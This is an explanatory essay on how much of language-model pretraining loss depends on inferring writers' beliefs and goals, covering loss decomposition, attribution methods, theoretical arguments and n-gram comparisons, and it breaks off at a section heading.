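# How much of language model pretraining loss depends on modeling writers' minds

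## What is the pretraining loss, and what would a writer's share of it be?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building one, and later stages turn the result into a chatbot. During pretraining, the model goes through an enormous body of text, most of it by human writers, and predicts each word from the words before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the words that actually came next slightly more probable.

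The people who wrote the training text had opinions, purposes and habits that affected which word they wrote next. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model predicting the next word can infer properties of the person likely to have produced the text so far, including beliefs and goals. Even if that is right, at least sometimes, nobody has directly measured how much of the model's predictive success it accounts for. The answer also depends on what "how much of the loss" means, because different meanings can give very different numbers.

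### The loss and its units

Models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words that a tokenizer has cut from the text beforehand. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) describes the usual method, which starts with single characters and repeatedly adds the most frequent adjacent pair as a new unit until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. As a result, common words become single tokens, while rare words are split into several.

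Take a letter to a newspaper that begins "The verdict was" and goes on "a disgrace". Say the tokenizer cuts the continuation into three tokens, "a", "dis" and "grace", and the model, seeing everything before each one, gives them probabilities of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2. The next-token loss is the average of minus the logarithm of those probabilities:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

The losses on the three tokens are 1.39, 2.08 and 0.69, which average to 1.39. This figure is in nats because it uses natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the same loss is 2 bits with base-2 logarithms. The loss depends only on the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A token's loss is zero if its probability was 1, and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. Researchers also call the average loss cross-entropy.

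Perplexity, which is e raised to the loss in nats, is exactly 4 here. Serrano and colleagues interpret it as a branching factor, meaning that on average the model is as uncertain as if it faced four equally likely tokens.

Losses per token are hard to compare between models. Dudy and Bedrick (2020), in *Are Some Words Worth More than Others?*, point out that two models with different tokenizers make different numbers of predictions on the same text, from vocabularies of different sizes. "Velociraptor" may be one prediction for one model and several for another. Many researchers therefore report bits per byte of text (a byte is roughly one English letter).

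### The part that no predictor can remove

No predictor could bring the loss to zero, because the writer could have gone on differently. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, set this out in the standard way. At each point in a text there is a distribution p over the next words that human writers would choose, and it has an entropy:

entropy = Σ p(w) × ln(1/p(w))

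In any given context, the model's expected loss is the entropy of writers' next-token choices plus an excess, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the writers' and is never negative. If writers at some point choose "guilty" and "unanimous" equally often, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.916 nats, of which 0.223 is excess. A perfect model would still have an expected loss of 0.693 nats. Averaged over all contexts, the entropy is the conditional entropy of the next token given the context, and the excess is the reducible loss.

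Arora and Goyal illustrate excess loss with the well-known sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A human reader has no doubt who feared violence, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model that assigns equal probability to the councilmen and the demonstrators has a loss of 0.69 nats, all of it reducible.

In their account, most of a large model's loss is the irreducible floor. A scaling law, a formula for how loss falls with size and data, puts that floor at 1.61 nats per token for DeepMind's Chinchilla models. The figure depends on the tokenizer, and calling it the entropy of language assumes that a model would learn the human distribution perfectly if its size and data grew without limit. We can't measure the floor from the text alone, because the corpus holds only one continuation of each context, so the loss on a given word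 doesn't show how much of it was above the floor. We could find that out only by asking people how they would continue the same context.

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses an easier method, estimating the entropy by taking the lowest loss that any of a set of models reaches, about 0.71 bits per byte. This estimate is an upper bound, so the true entropy may be lower. In that case, the reducible loss is larger than it appears, and any share of it attributed to writer modeling would be too large.

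The floor also depends on what the predictor can see. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) splits the extra loss of a model with a short context into a penalty for the missing context, which would remain even if the model were perfect, and the model's own error. A writer's unstated decisions are missing context too. If the letter-writer had settled on "a disgrace" before starting the sentence, a predictor that knew this could be nearly certain of the next token, while one given only "The verdict was" could not. A model can therefore reduce its loss by learning to infer what the earlier text reveals about the writer's mind, but the loss from what the text leaves hidden is part of the floor, and no amount of training on text will remove it.

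### Writers, characters and their traits

The writer is whoever produced the text, and a character is a person described in it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give an example from a base model, one that has been through pretraining only. In the prompt, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job and does not know that he is after the same job. In the model's continuation, David gives a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues hold that writing this continuation requires modeling the beliefs, intentions and desires of both characters "and of the story's implicit author".

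The author and the characters have separate minds. The author knows what Linda does not, and wants a dilemma. A model could predict David's betrayal from his ambition, or from the tendency of stories that open this way to end badly, which is a fact about authors. So a test showing that a model tracks Linda's beliefs is evidence that it models characters, but little evidence that it models the writer. In a letter to the editor, the writer's may be the only mind to model. Some text has no mind behind it in the relevant sense. Andreas notes that real training sets include text from automated processes and text that someone wrote with no particular communicative intention.

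Writers' traits also need dividing, into surface traits and mental traits. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) define a persona as the set of latent characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, "such as traits, values, and style", and observe that inferring them can make the speaker's text easier to predict. Latent characteristics shape the text without appearing in it. This definition is too broad for measuring a share of the loss because it covers both kinds of trait. Surface traits, such as topic, register, dialect and style, show in the wording, and a model could exploit them by matching words to words. Mental traits are beliefs, goals, intentions and norms.

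*The Author-Topic Model for Authors and Documents* (2012) compared three statistical models of conference papers: one built on topics, one on authors, and one that combined the two. The author model and the combined model were given the authors' names. The author model did worst, but the combined model had a lower perplexity than the topic model when the models had seen few of a paper's words, because the name gave it a better starting guess about the content. Knowing the writer lowered the loss in that case, but this required only a list of the subjects each author works on. Wording and opinion are not always separate, though, since someone who writes "scheme" where others write "reform" has also revealed an opinion.

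### What "share" could mean

A newspaper's letters page might cover a government plan, with half the letters from supporters, who always call it a "reform", and half from opponents, who always call it a "scheme". The first time a letter uses one of these words, if nothing earlier reveals the writer's side, the best prediction gives each word a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 nats. The second time, the loss on that word can drop to zero, because the first use has revealed the writer's side.

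The removal share is how much the loss would rise if the language model lost its writer model, meaning any internal state that tracks properties of the text's producer and changes the predictions. At the first mention the loss would not rise, because there was nothing to track. At the second it could rise by the full 0.69.

The information share is how far the loss would fall if the predictor knew more about the writer. Write X for the next token, C for the context and S for the writer's state. For an ideal predictor the fall is the mutual information between X and S given C:

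I(X; S | C) = H(X | C) − H(X | C, S)

where H is conditional entropy. At the first mention, learning which side the writer is on saves 0.69 nats. At the second it saves nothing, because the context has already settled the matter. So the information share is high exactly where the removal share is low. A small information share might mean that writers' minds hardly affect wording, or it might mean that the text had already given them away and that a good model makes heavy use of them. A real model muddies this further. Telling it about the writer may also hand it something it could have inferred from the context and failed to, so the measured fall is the mutual information plus any reduction in the model's own excess.

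The writer's state gives as much information about the next token as the next token gives about the writer's state. *MOSAIC* (2024), a method for detecting machine-written text, defines this quantity the second way, with the identity of the generating model in place of the writer's state.

The improvement share is the fraction of the latest drop in loss that came from modeling writers. It can be large even when the overall contribution of writer modeling is tiny. Guessing uniformly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8 nats per token. Suppose one model reaches 2.0 without any writer modeling, and its successor reaches 1.9, with 0.03 nats of the gain coming from inferences about writers. Writer modeling then accounts for 30 percent of the improvement but about 0.3 percent of the successor's total reduction from uniform guessing. The improvement share helps show what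 training is currently pushing a model to learn, but it is a poor guide to what the model's predictions mostly rest on.

Of the three, removal looks most like an ordinary experiment, and researchers have tried it on a simpler property than the writer's mind. The method in *LEACE* (2023) changes a model's internal activations just enough that no linear classifier can recover a chosen concept from them. The researchers erased part of speech at every layer of Meta's LLaMA 7B, and the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing the same number of randomly chosen directions left the loss at 0.69, so the increase was specific to part of speech.

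The result also depends on the erasure method. In the same experiment, a cruder method drove the loss to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 of a predictor that ignores context and uses only token frequencies, so it clearly damaged more than the information it targeted. Linear erasure can also remove too little, because information that the model stores in nonlinear form survives it. The share depends on the denominator as well. The 1.04-bit rise from the more precise method is 150 percent of the original loss, which makes no sense as a share, but it is 47 percent of the 2.21-bit gap between the intact model and the frequency-only predictor.

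### Credit depends on the order

When the plan comes up a second time, a model can get the word right either by inferring that the writer opposes the plan or by repeating the word the letter used before. Disabling either ability alone does not change the loss, but disabling both raises it by 0.69 nats. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes the general problem that two perfectly correlated cues, each highly predictive, both look unimportant when a researcher removes them one at a time.

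Most cues overlap only partly, which changes the writer's share of the loss but does not reduce it to zero. Here are hypothetical losses for a predictor with access to cues from wording, cues about the writer, both, or neither.

| Cues available | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2.00 |
| Wording only | 1.70 |
| Writer only | 1.80 |
| Both | 1.65 |

Together, the wording and writer cues reduce the loss by 0.35. Adding the wording cue first reduces it by 0.30, which leaves 0.05, or 14 percent of the total reduction, for the writer cue. Adding the writer cue first reduces the loss by 0.20, or 57 percent of the total. The text and the predictor are the same in both calculations, so the writer's share differs only because of the order in which the cues are added.

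Two cues can also reduce the loss by more together than the sum of their separate reductions. Suppose a writer answers a yes-or-no question, the true answer is equally likely to be either, and the writer is equally likely to be honest or lying in both cases. Knowing only the true answer doesn't help predict the written answer, and neither does knowing only whether the writer is lying. Knowing both makes the written answer certain. If the cues are added one at a time, the full 0.69-nat reduction is therefore credited to whichever is added second.

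Information theorists have been trying since 2010 to separate the overlap between cues from what each cue contributes alone, a problem called partial information decomposition. Two cues give four unknown parts (shared, unique to each cue, and available only from the combination) but only three measurable quantities. In the table's case, if no part can be negative, the shared part is between 0.15 and 0.20 nats and the writer's unique part is between 0 and 0.05, and the measurements cannot narrow either range. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 proposals for defining the missing quantity and find no consensus on which is best.

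*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) proves that no rule for dividing information among sources can meet three natural requirements at once: no part is negative, relabeling the outcomes changes nothing, and the parts for a two-piece target equal those for the first piece plus those for the second given the first. The third is awkward to give up here, because a language model's loss on a passage is a sum over tokens in the same way.

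Covert and colleagues use the Shapley value, a convention from game theory that averages a cue's contribution over every order of adding the cues. With an optimal model and cross-entropy loss, it is a weighted average of conditional mutual informations. In the table, it gives the writer 0.125 nats, or 36 percent. It gives each cue a single number, and the numbers add up to the total, but they depend on which competing cues the researcher lists. At the second mention of the plan, repetition and the writer's opinion would each get half the credit. If the letter's headline is counted as a third cue, sufficient by itself, the opinion's share drops to a third, although the model's behavior hasn't changed. In very simple cases, cues contribute additively and the order doesn't matter, but whether a language model's loss divides into separate skills this way is an empirical question. Where it doesn't,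 the two ends of the range, 0.05 and 0.20 nats in the table, are more informative than the average.

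## Why might predicting text require a model of its writer?

The writers in a web corpus disagree about many things. One page recommends a vaccine and another warns against it, and no single set of opinions would predict both. But each page is usually consistent with itself, because it expresses one person's opinions. A model that can tell from the first paragraph what kind of person is writing can therefore predict the second paragraph better.

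### A corpus with many writers

Andreas makes this argument using the belief-desire-intention model, a standard account of agency from philosophy. A writer's beliefs and desires lead them to form an intention to communicate something, which they then put into words. The training set contains only the words. From them, a language model learns roughly how probable each text is across the whole population of writers.

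The writers still matter for prediction. Write C for the context and s for a writer, or a type of writer. The best possible prediction averages over the writers:

p(next word | C) = Σ p(s | C) × p(next word | C, s)

By Bayes' rule, the weight on each writer is

p(s | C) ∝ p(s) × p(C | s)

In predicting the next word, a writer's habits count for more if that writer is common in the corpus, and if that writer was likely to produce the text so far. Before the first word, each writer's weight in the prediction is their share of the corpus. Each new word then shifts these weights.

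Andreas gives the example of a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". Predicting the next word takes grammar and some general knowledge. But if the next word is "sentient", predicting the rest of the sentence takes some idea of what else a person who thinks rutabagas are sentient is likely to believe. Few people in the training data hold this view, so counting what usually follows the phrase would help little. A model that had learned which odd beliefs tend to go together could still make a reasonable guess.

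Andreas claims that real models sometimes make such inferences, partially and approximately, and that the results affect their predictions. The averaging formula shows that such inferences would lower the loss, but not that models make them or use the results. Andreas therefore also turns to experiments, including one on an artificial encyclopedia whose authors have known beliefs.

### What it is worth to know the writer

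Suppose two writers, A and B, are equally common in a corpus about medicines. Whenever either of them judges a drug, they use the word "safe" or "risky". A writes "safe" with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Here is the expected loss on that word for a model that makes the best use of its context.

| What the context shows about the writer | Probability of "safe" | Expected loss (nats) |
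|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 90 percent likely to be A | 0.82 | 0.471 |
| Certain to be A | 0.90 | 0.325 |

The 0.82 in the middle row is the weighted average 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, and the loss follows from it:

−0.82 × ln 0.82 − 0.18 × ln 0.18 = 0.471

The 0.325 in the last row is irreducible, because even A sometimes writes "risky".

One earlier use of "safe" makes A 90 percent likely. The expected loss is 0.693 on a document's first judgment of a drug and 0.471 on the second. It falls only to 0.408 on the third, because the first two judgments contradict each other in 18 percent of documents, which returns the odds to even. With more judgments the loss approaches 0.325, its value when the writer is known. Seeing one judgment therefore gives the model 60 percent of the reduction in loss that it would get from knowing the writer.

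Inferring the wrong writer increases a model's loss. If the context shows nothing about the writer and the model still gives "safe" a probability of 0.82, its expected loss is 0.957, compared with 0.693 for a probability of 0.5. Training therefore favors inferences about writers only as far as the text supports them.

Most words in a document are not like this one. If one token in 200 is, a model with 90 percent confidence about the writer lowers its average loss by 0.222/200, or about 0.001 nats per token. The estimated minimum loss for the Chinchilla models is more than a thousand times as large.

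The figure of one token in 200 is an assumption, and at one in 20 the saving would be ten times as large. The saving depends even more on how much the writers differ. If A and B wrote "safe" with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, knowing the writer for certain would save 0.020 nats on the word instead of 0.368. The difference between the writers is four times smaller, but the saving is about 18 times smaller, so knowing about a belief that only slightly affects someone's choice of words would barely improve the prediction of any one word. The improvements could still add up over a long document if the belief affects many words.

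### An inference about the writer or a count of words

In the two-writer corpus, the odds that the writer is A are 9 to the power n, where n is the number of times "safe" has appeared minus the number of times "risky" has. A program that keeps this tally and looks up the matching probability makes the same predictions as a program that represents A and B and reasons about which of them is writing. Both have the same loss on every document, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor either program. The tally meets the definition of a writer model because it tracks a property of the text's producer and changes the predictions, but few people would say it models anyone's mind.

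*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) uses the example of a scene in a bar. A model that sees only the last few words would not know the setting, and might continue with "three course menu". A statistician can describe the missing information as a long-range influence of the word "bar", or as a latent context that belongs to the whole document and changes the probabilities of its words. A writer's opinion can be described in the same two ways.

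*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) defines exactly what a model must retain from earlier text. A summary of that text is sufficient if it determines the probabilities for the next token. A model that keeps such a summary and can compute the probabilities from it reaches the lowest possible loss on that token, and nothing else about the earlier text matters to that loss. For the two-writer corpus, one number is sufficient, either the tally or the probability that the writer is A.

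A language model's limited number of parameters is a reason to expect it to learn something more general than tallies of which words occur together. If 50 words each lean towards one side of a political dispute, a table of how strongly each word predicts each other word needs 1,225 entries, one for every pair. If the writer's side explains all of these associations, the model can instead store 50 numbers, one lean per word, and keep a running estimate of the side. This leaves more parameters for everything else. How far training finds such solutions is an empirical question.

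*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to think that learning to predict text can lead a model to represent the concepts behind it. It assumes that latent concepts generate the text, and that once we know the concepts, the earlier words tell us nothing more about the next one. With enough data, a flexible enough model and successful training, the model's predictions approach the true probabilities, and its internal representations are then mathematically tied to the probabilities of the concepts given the text. The assumption about earlier words is strong, because "Angeles" follows "Los" whatever the writer has in mind. The result can cover such cases only if "concept" is broad enough to include the previous word, so a concept in this sense need not be mental.

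### When prediction is harder than writing

Real writers are not as simple to model as the writers of "safe" and "risky". Yudkowsky (2023), a theorist of AI risk, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. (GPTs are OpenAI's family of language models.) Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its two prime factors. The writer only had to choose two primes and multiply them. The model gets the product first, so to predict the primes it has to factor the product, which is far harder when the primes are large.

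Yudkowsky argues that text can be harder to predict than to write. The writer of a scientific paper's results section only had to report what happened, while a model has to predict it. A model also has a fixed number of computing steps to predict each token, even in text that someone polished for days. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make takes detailed knowledge of that person. Yudkowsky concludes that the loss rewards a model for capturing "what you were thinking".

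Much of this difficulty has nothing to do with minds. Factoring a number doesn't require knowing anything about whoever typed it, and the outcome of an experiment depends on the world. The writer's mind matters most when the writer makes mistakes or arbitrary choices. As an example of an arbitrary choice, Yudkowsky imagines someone who is asked to make up random words and says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", and a predictor so powerful that it gives "mongo" a 20 percent probability after seeing the first three words.

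The primes and the made-up words are hard to predict for different reasons. The product determines the two primes, apart from their order, so nearly all of a model's loss on them is reducible, even if no feasible amount of training would reduce it. Nothing comparable determines "mongo". If the first three words carry no information about the fourth, the loss on it is irreducible, and training does not push the model to represent the speaker in more detail. Yudkowsky's predictor may also have read the speaker's entire social media history, which adds context and so could lower the irreducible loss.

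Critics agreed that the task keeps getting harder past human level, but they denied that this shows what a model will learn. Perfect prediction of lottery numbers would also score very well on a loss function. Real models have limited computation, and training tends to use it where it reduces the loss most. Some of a person's mistakes are systematic, and reproducing the process behind them may be the way to predict them with the least computation. Others are random, and predicting them in detail would take an enormous amount of computation, even if it were possible.

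One critic compared the argument to a game of rock paper scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. The game is in one sense extremely hard, because perfect play requires breaking the encryption. But if we train a program on it and the program wins a third of the time, as it would by playing at random, we can't infer anything about the program from the difficulty of perfect play.

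Some of the dispute was over how much Yudkowsky had claimed. Defenders in the comments read his post as saying only that the loss keeps favoring better predictions after a model reaches human ability, which critics accept. Another commenter objected that the post's title goes further, since an argument about the training task doesn't settle what the trained system is. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares models with people, who on one level of description also predict their next sense data, though that description tells us very little about what people think about.

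The critics have the stronger argument on the present question. Yudkowsky's argument shows that there is no obvious limit to how much detail about a writer could lower the loss, but not how much of that detail a model of a given size will learn. The saving of 0.001 nats per token in the two-writer example competes with every other way of lowering the loss.

### Can text reveal what someone meant?

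A more basic objection is that text doesn't contain the information a model would need. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), distinguish form, any observable realization of language such as marks on a page, from meaning, the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke. They take understanding an expression to mean recovering the intent behind it. They argue that a system trained only on form never encounters these intents, so it can't learn how expressions relate to them, no matter how much text it processes.

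They illustrate this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one speaker's replies accurately. It then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It handles small talk well. When the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can get by with "Cool idea, great job!" But when she is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't help, because it has never connected the words to sticks or bears.

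Most of this argument is compatible with writer modeling. The octopus predicts replies very well, and Bender and Koller write that whatever it learned "is a reflection of A and B's communicative intents". A state that reflects the speakers' intents and improves predictions is a writer model, whether or not it amounts to understanding them. Their conclusion is about what the state means, which doesn't affect the loss because the loss depends only on the predictions.

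Bender and Koller also make a claim about prediction, but their argument for it is weaker. They argue that people constantly form new intents, so an octopus that learned language only by observing people's messages would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, and its language would eventually diverge from a real speaker's. This assumes that a learner without access to intents can only memorize. Andreas replies that models can learn latent variables from text without labels, as they learn syntax. One of his examples is a model trained on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. The activity of a single unit in the network predicted with 92 percent accuracy whether a review was positive, and setting that unit high or low changed the sentiment of the reviews the model wrote.

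Bender and Koller could correctly point out that the researchers needed ratings from outside the text to learn what the unit represented, but the unit was lowering the loss before anyone interpreted it. A fairer objection is that approval in a product review shows plainly in the wording, so it is close to a surface trait, and the example provides little evidence about harder cases such as hidden motives.

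Text also contains more information about intent than the octopus story suggests. Bender and Koller accept a version of this point for programming languages. They argue that a model couldn't learn what Java programs do from the code alone, but note that public Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. They reply that the model's developers would have to equip it to recognize the tests. But a next-token predictor doesn't need this help, because working out the expected output lowers its loss on the tokens that state it. Novels, interviews and court reports similarly pair what people said with accounts of why they said it.

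The bear example has also become less convincing. When Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the model generated "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible answers to such pleas. This is evidence against the forecast that performance would break down, but it is imperfect because chatbots receive further training after pretraining and often learn from images as well as text.

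### What the text leaves open

Even a perfect predictor can be wrong about the writer, because it can only average over what the text doesn't reveal. Corielli (2026), in *Formalizing the Sufficiency Gap*, shows this with a model that has two possible sources of a string of zeros and ones. One source alternates strictly, and the other tosses a fair coin, which sometimes produces an alternating string by chance. If the string so far makes the alternating source 90 percent likely, an ideal predictor gives the alternating continuation a probability of 0.95. If the source was actually the coin, the expected loss on the next symbol is 1.52 nats, more than double the 0.693 for a predictor given the source. Averaged over both possibilities, the loss is 0.199, and no predictor that has only the string can do better.

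Outside information can help, depending on its reliability. In Corielli's model, a hint that points to the coin overturns the 90 percent presumption of an alternating source only if it is more than 90 percent reliable. After a hint that is 80 percent reliable, the alternating source is still 69 percent likely. A language model must also have learned what such hints mean. A byline or date at the top of a document might reveal a lot about its writer, but a model that has rarely seen one in training may not be able to use it.

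The writers of real text can be just as hard to tell apart. A parody of a conspiracy theory may match a sincere version word for word for several paragraphs. If parodists usually end with a joke, telling the two apart lowers the loss on the ending, to the extent that the earlier text contains clues that it is a parody. If a parodist never breaks character, the two texts are identical, and training would not reward a model for distinguishing them. Likewise, distinguishing sincere praise for a kettle from paid praise lowers the loss only if the payment affects the text, perhaps because the paid reviewer never mentions a fault.

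In theory, therefore, a model benefits from distinguishing between writers only where the difference changes the probabilities of later tokens and the earlier text offers some clue to it. Even then, something as crude as a tally can be enough. More broadly, the reason predicting tokens yields widely useful representations is still "incompletely understood", according to *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026). How much modeling writers' minds affects the loss depends on how often writers' beliefs and goals affect their words, how strongly, and how early in a document they show. These are facts about existing text that can't be derived from arguments about ideal predictors.

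## How much can word-sequence statistics predict?

The simplest way to predict from context is to count word sequences. An n-gram is a run of n words, and an n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it. Suppose "verdict was" occurs 200 times in a training corpus, followed by "guilty" 90 times, "unanimous" 50 times and "a" 20 times. After "The verdict was", a 3-gram model then gives "a" a probability of 20/200, or 0.1. If the next word is "a", the loss is 2.30 nats.

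Raw counts give zero probability to sequences that the corpus doesn't contain. If "disgrace" never follows "was a" in the corpus, a raw 3-gram model has infinite loss on any text that includes "was a disgrace". Practical n-gram models therefore reserve some probability for unseen continuations, or back off to the statistics of shorter sequences, such as how often "disgrace" follows "a", or how common "disgrace" is overall.

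### Counting against transformers

*One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) reports a perplexity of 67.6 for a 5-gram model. On the same benchmark, *GNN-LM* (2021) lists 21.8 for a 0.8-billion-parameter transformer, the type of neural network used for most current language models. *Advancing State of the Art in Language Modeling* (2023) gives a similar pair of results for WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles, and *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) gives one for speech that adults addressed to children.

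| Text | 5-gram perplexity | Transformer perplexity | Difference in loss (nats per word) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Billion Word | 67.6 | 21.8 | 1.13 |
| WikiText-2 | 141.5 | 55.4 | 0.94 |
| Speech to children | 24.4 | 19.7 | 0.21 |

The One Billion Word vocabulary has 793,471 entries, so uniform guessing would give a loss of 13.58 nats. The 5-gram model reduces this to 4.21 and the transformer to 3.08. The 5-gram model, which uses only word counts and four words of context, therefore achieves 89 percent of the transformer's reduction. This percentage makes counting look more effective than it is, because even a list of word frequencies would improve greatly on uniform guessing.

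The remaining 1.13 nats is an upper limit of sorts on what this transformer gained from everything that a 5-gram model misses, including grammar, facts and any knowledge of writers. Knowledge of writers probably accounts for little of this gain, because the benchmark consists of shuffled sentences and a model has at most the current sentence from which to infer anything about its writer.

A 5-gram model isn't entirely blind to writers, however, since a phrase such as "this so-called reform" comes mostly from a plan's opponents.

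Counting longer sequences helps only a little. On the same benchmark, *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (2014) found that going from 5-grams to 8-grams lowered perplexity from 67.6 to 62.9, a reduction in loss of 0.07 nats. With a cruder way of handling unseen sequences, perplexity rose from 79.9 to 83.5. Most eight-word sequences in new text never appeared in the training data, so the model has no counts for them.

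Transformers do better than counting methods partly because they can treat similar sequences alike. Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, generated artificial languages from random n-gram models and trained transformers on them. When every sequence had its own arbitrary continuation probabilities, counting did better. In one such language, with 16 symbols and 6-grams, the excess loss per string was about 50 for the best counting method and 86 for the transformers. When related sequences had related probabilities, the transformers did better on all but the simpler languages. With 256 symbols and 12-grams, their excess loss was 34, against 90 for counting. English is more like the second kind of language, since what follows "the tired dog" is much like what follows "the weary dog".

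Transformers don't learn every useful n-gram count, though. *Infini-gram* (2024) combined neural models with n-gram counts from corpora of up to a trillion tokens, and the mixture predicted text better than the neural models alone.

### Fitting n-gram rules to a transformer

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how much of what a transformer predicts can be reproduced from counts. It defines a set of rules, each of which uses up to seven tokens before the one to be predicted. A rule keeps each of those tokens, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard. For the context "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed exactly those three words in the training data. Another drops "tired" and counts what followed "the dog". A third replaces "tired" with a wildcard, which combines the counts for "the tired dog", "the brown dog", "the furry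 dog" and so on. With seven tokens of context there are 378 distinct rules.

For every token in a sample of new text, Nguyen compared the transformer's probabilities with those from each rule, picked the closest rule, and checked whether that rule and the transformer had the same most probable next token. The top tokens matched for 79 percent of tokens in TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote, and for 68 percent in Wikipedia. With a different measure of closeness, the figures were 78 and 65 percent. The TinyStories model had 160 million parameters and the Wikipedia model 1.4 billion. Each sample was only about 20,000 tokens long.

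These percentages are much higher than many people would have guessed, but they are not shares of the loss. One reason is that Nguyen picked the rule after seeing the transformer's answer. Among 378 weather forecasters, one will usually agree with the national weather service on a given day, but the forecasters couldn't replace the service unless people knew in advance which one to believe. A single fixed rule, which backs off to the longest match in the training data up to seven tokens, agreed with the transformer on only 57 percent of tokens in TinyStories and 44 percent in Wikipedia. Some of that shortfall comes from the fixed rule's inability to use wildcards or drop words. But even among rules that use only an unbroken run of the latest tokens, choosing the best length for each context raised agreement by nine points over fixed backoff on both corpora.

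The choice of rule could itself depend on a model of the writer. A transformer might infer that a letter-writer opposes the plan, then make the same prediction as the counts for some phrase that opponents use. Nguyen would record the match with an n-gram rule but not the inference that made it the right rule. Nguyen states that the rules describe the predictions and don't explain them.

The other reason is that the loss depends on the probability of the word that actually came next, which is often not the top prediction. In a story that continued "Roxy loved to climb", both the transformer and its closest rule gave "play" the highest probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the transformer gave "play" 0.4 and "climb" 0.2, while the rule gave them 0.7 and 0.02. The loss on "climb" would then be 1.61 nats for the transformer and 3.91 for the rule. Nguyen also compared the full distributions,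 using a distance that is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no tokens in common. Even for the closest rule, the average distance was 0.27 on TinyStories and 0.39 on Wikipedia.

Nguyen's results for models of different sizes show that agreement and loss are only loosely connected. Going from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters lowered the loss on Wikipedia from 2.63 to 2.26 nats per token, but top-token agreement with the closest rule rose only from 64 to 65 percent. This measure didn't detect whatever the larger model had learned that lowered its loss.

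The choice of corpora also matters. A single AI model wrote all of TinyStories from templates, and Wikipedia's editors try to keep their opinions out of it. Tracking the writer therefore helps a model less on these corpora than it would on forums or opinion pages, so n-gram rules should do relatively well on them.

### Rising n-grams during training

Nguyen also found that a transformer's predictions get closer to those of the short rules early in training, then move away from them while still getting closer to those of the longer rules. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, checked whether this happens in general. They examined 1,418 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training). The models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, covered two training corpora,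 and included two alternatives to the transformer, Mamba and RWKV.

The researchers took about 78,000 words in sentences that did not occur in the training data. For each word, they compared the model's log-probability with the log-probabilities from n-grams of one to five words, counted in the training corpus. Every model's predictions first resembled word frequencies, then 2-gram predictions, then 3-grams, and so on up to 5-grams. The larger models ended up further from the short n-grams than the smaller ones did. Across the three architectures, models that saw the same data in the same order had log-probabilities with a correlation of at least 0.93 from the 80th training step onwards.

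Michaelov and colleagues then tried to predict a model's log-probabilities from three quantities: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and how similar its meaning is to the words before it. At their peak during training, these explained between 86 and 98 percent of the variance, depending on the model. That share later fell, but it never dropped below half after the first 128 steps.

The 98 percent figure comes from early in training, when the model is close to a frequency list and so still has a high loss. For the largest models late in training, the figure is much nearer to half. It is also a share of variance explained, which differs from the share of loss explained. If a model's loss on every test word were exactly half the 5-gram model's, the 5-gram probabilities would explain 100 percent of the variance, even though the model would predict the words far better.

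Explained variance fell furthest in the largest Pythia models, late in training, when they already outperformed the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the large models were picking up more complex cues. These might include grammar, facts and the writer's intentions, but the study can't separate their effects. Its test sentences also had no surrounding text, so a model could infer little about who had written them.

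### People at the same task

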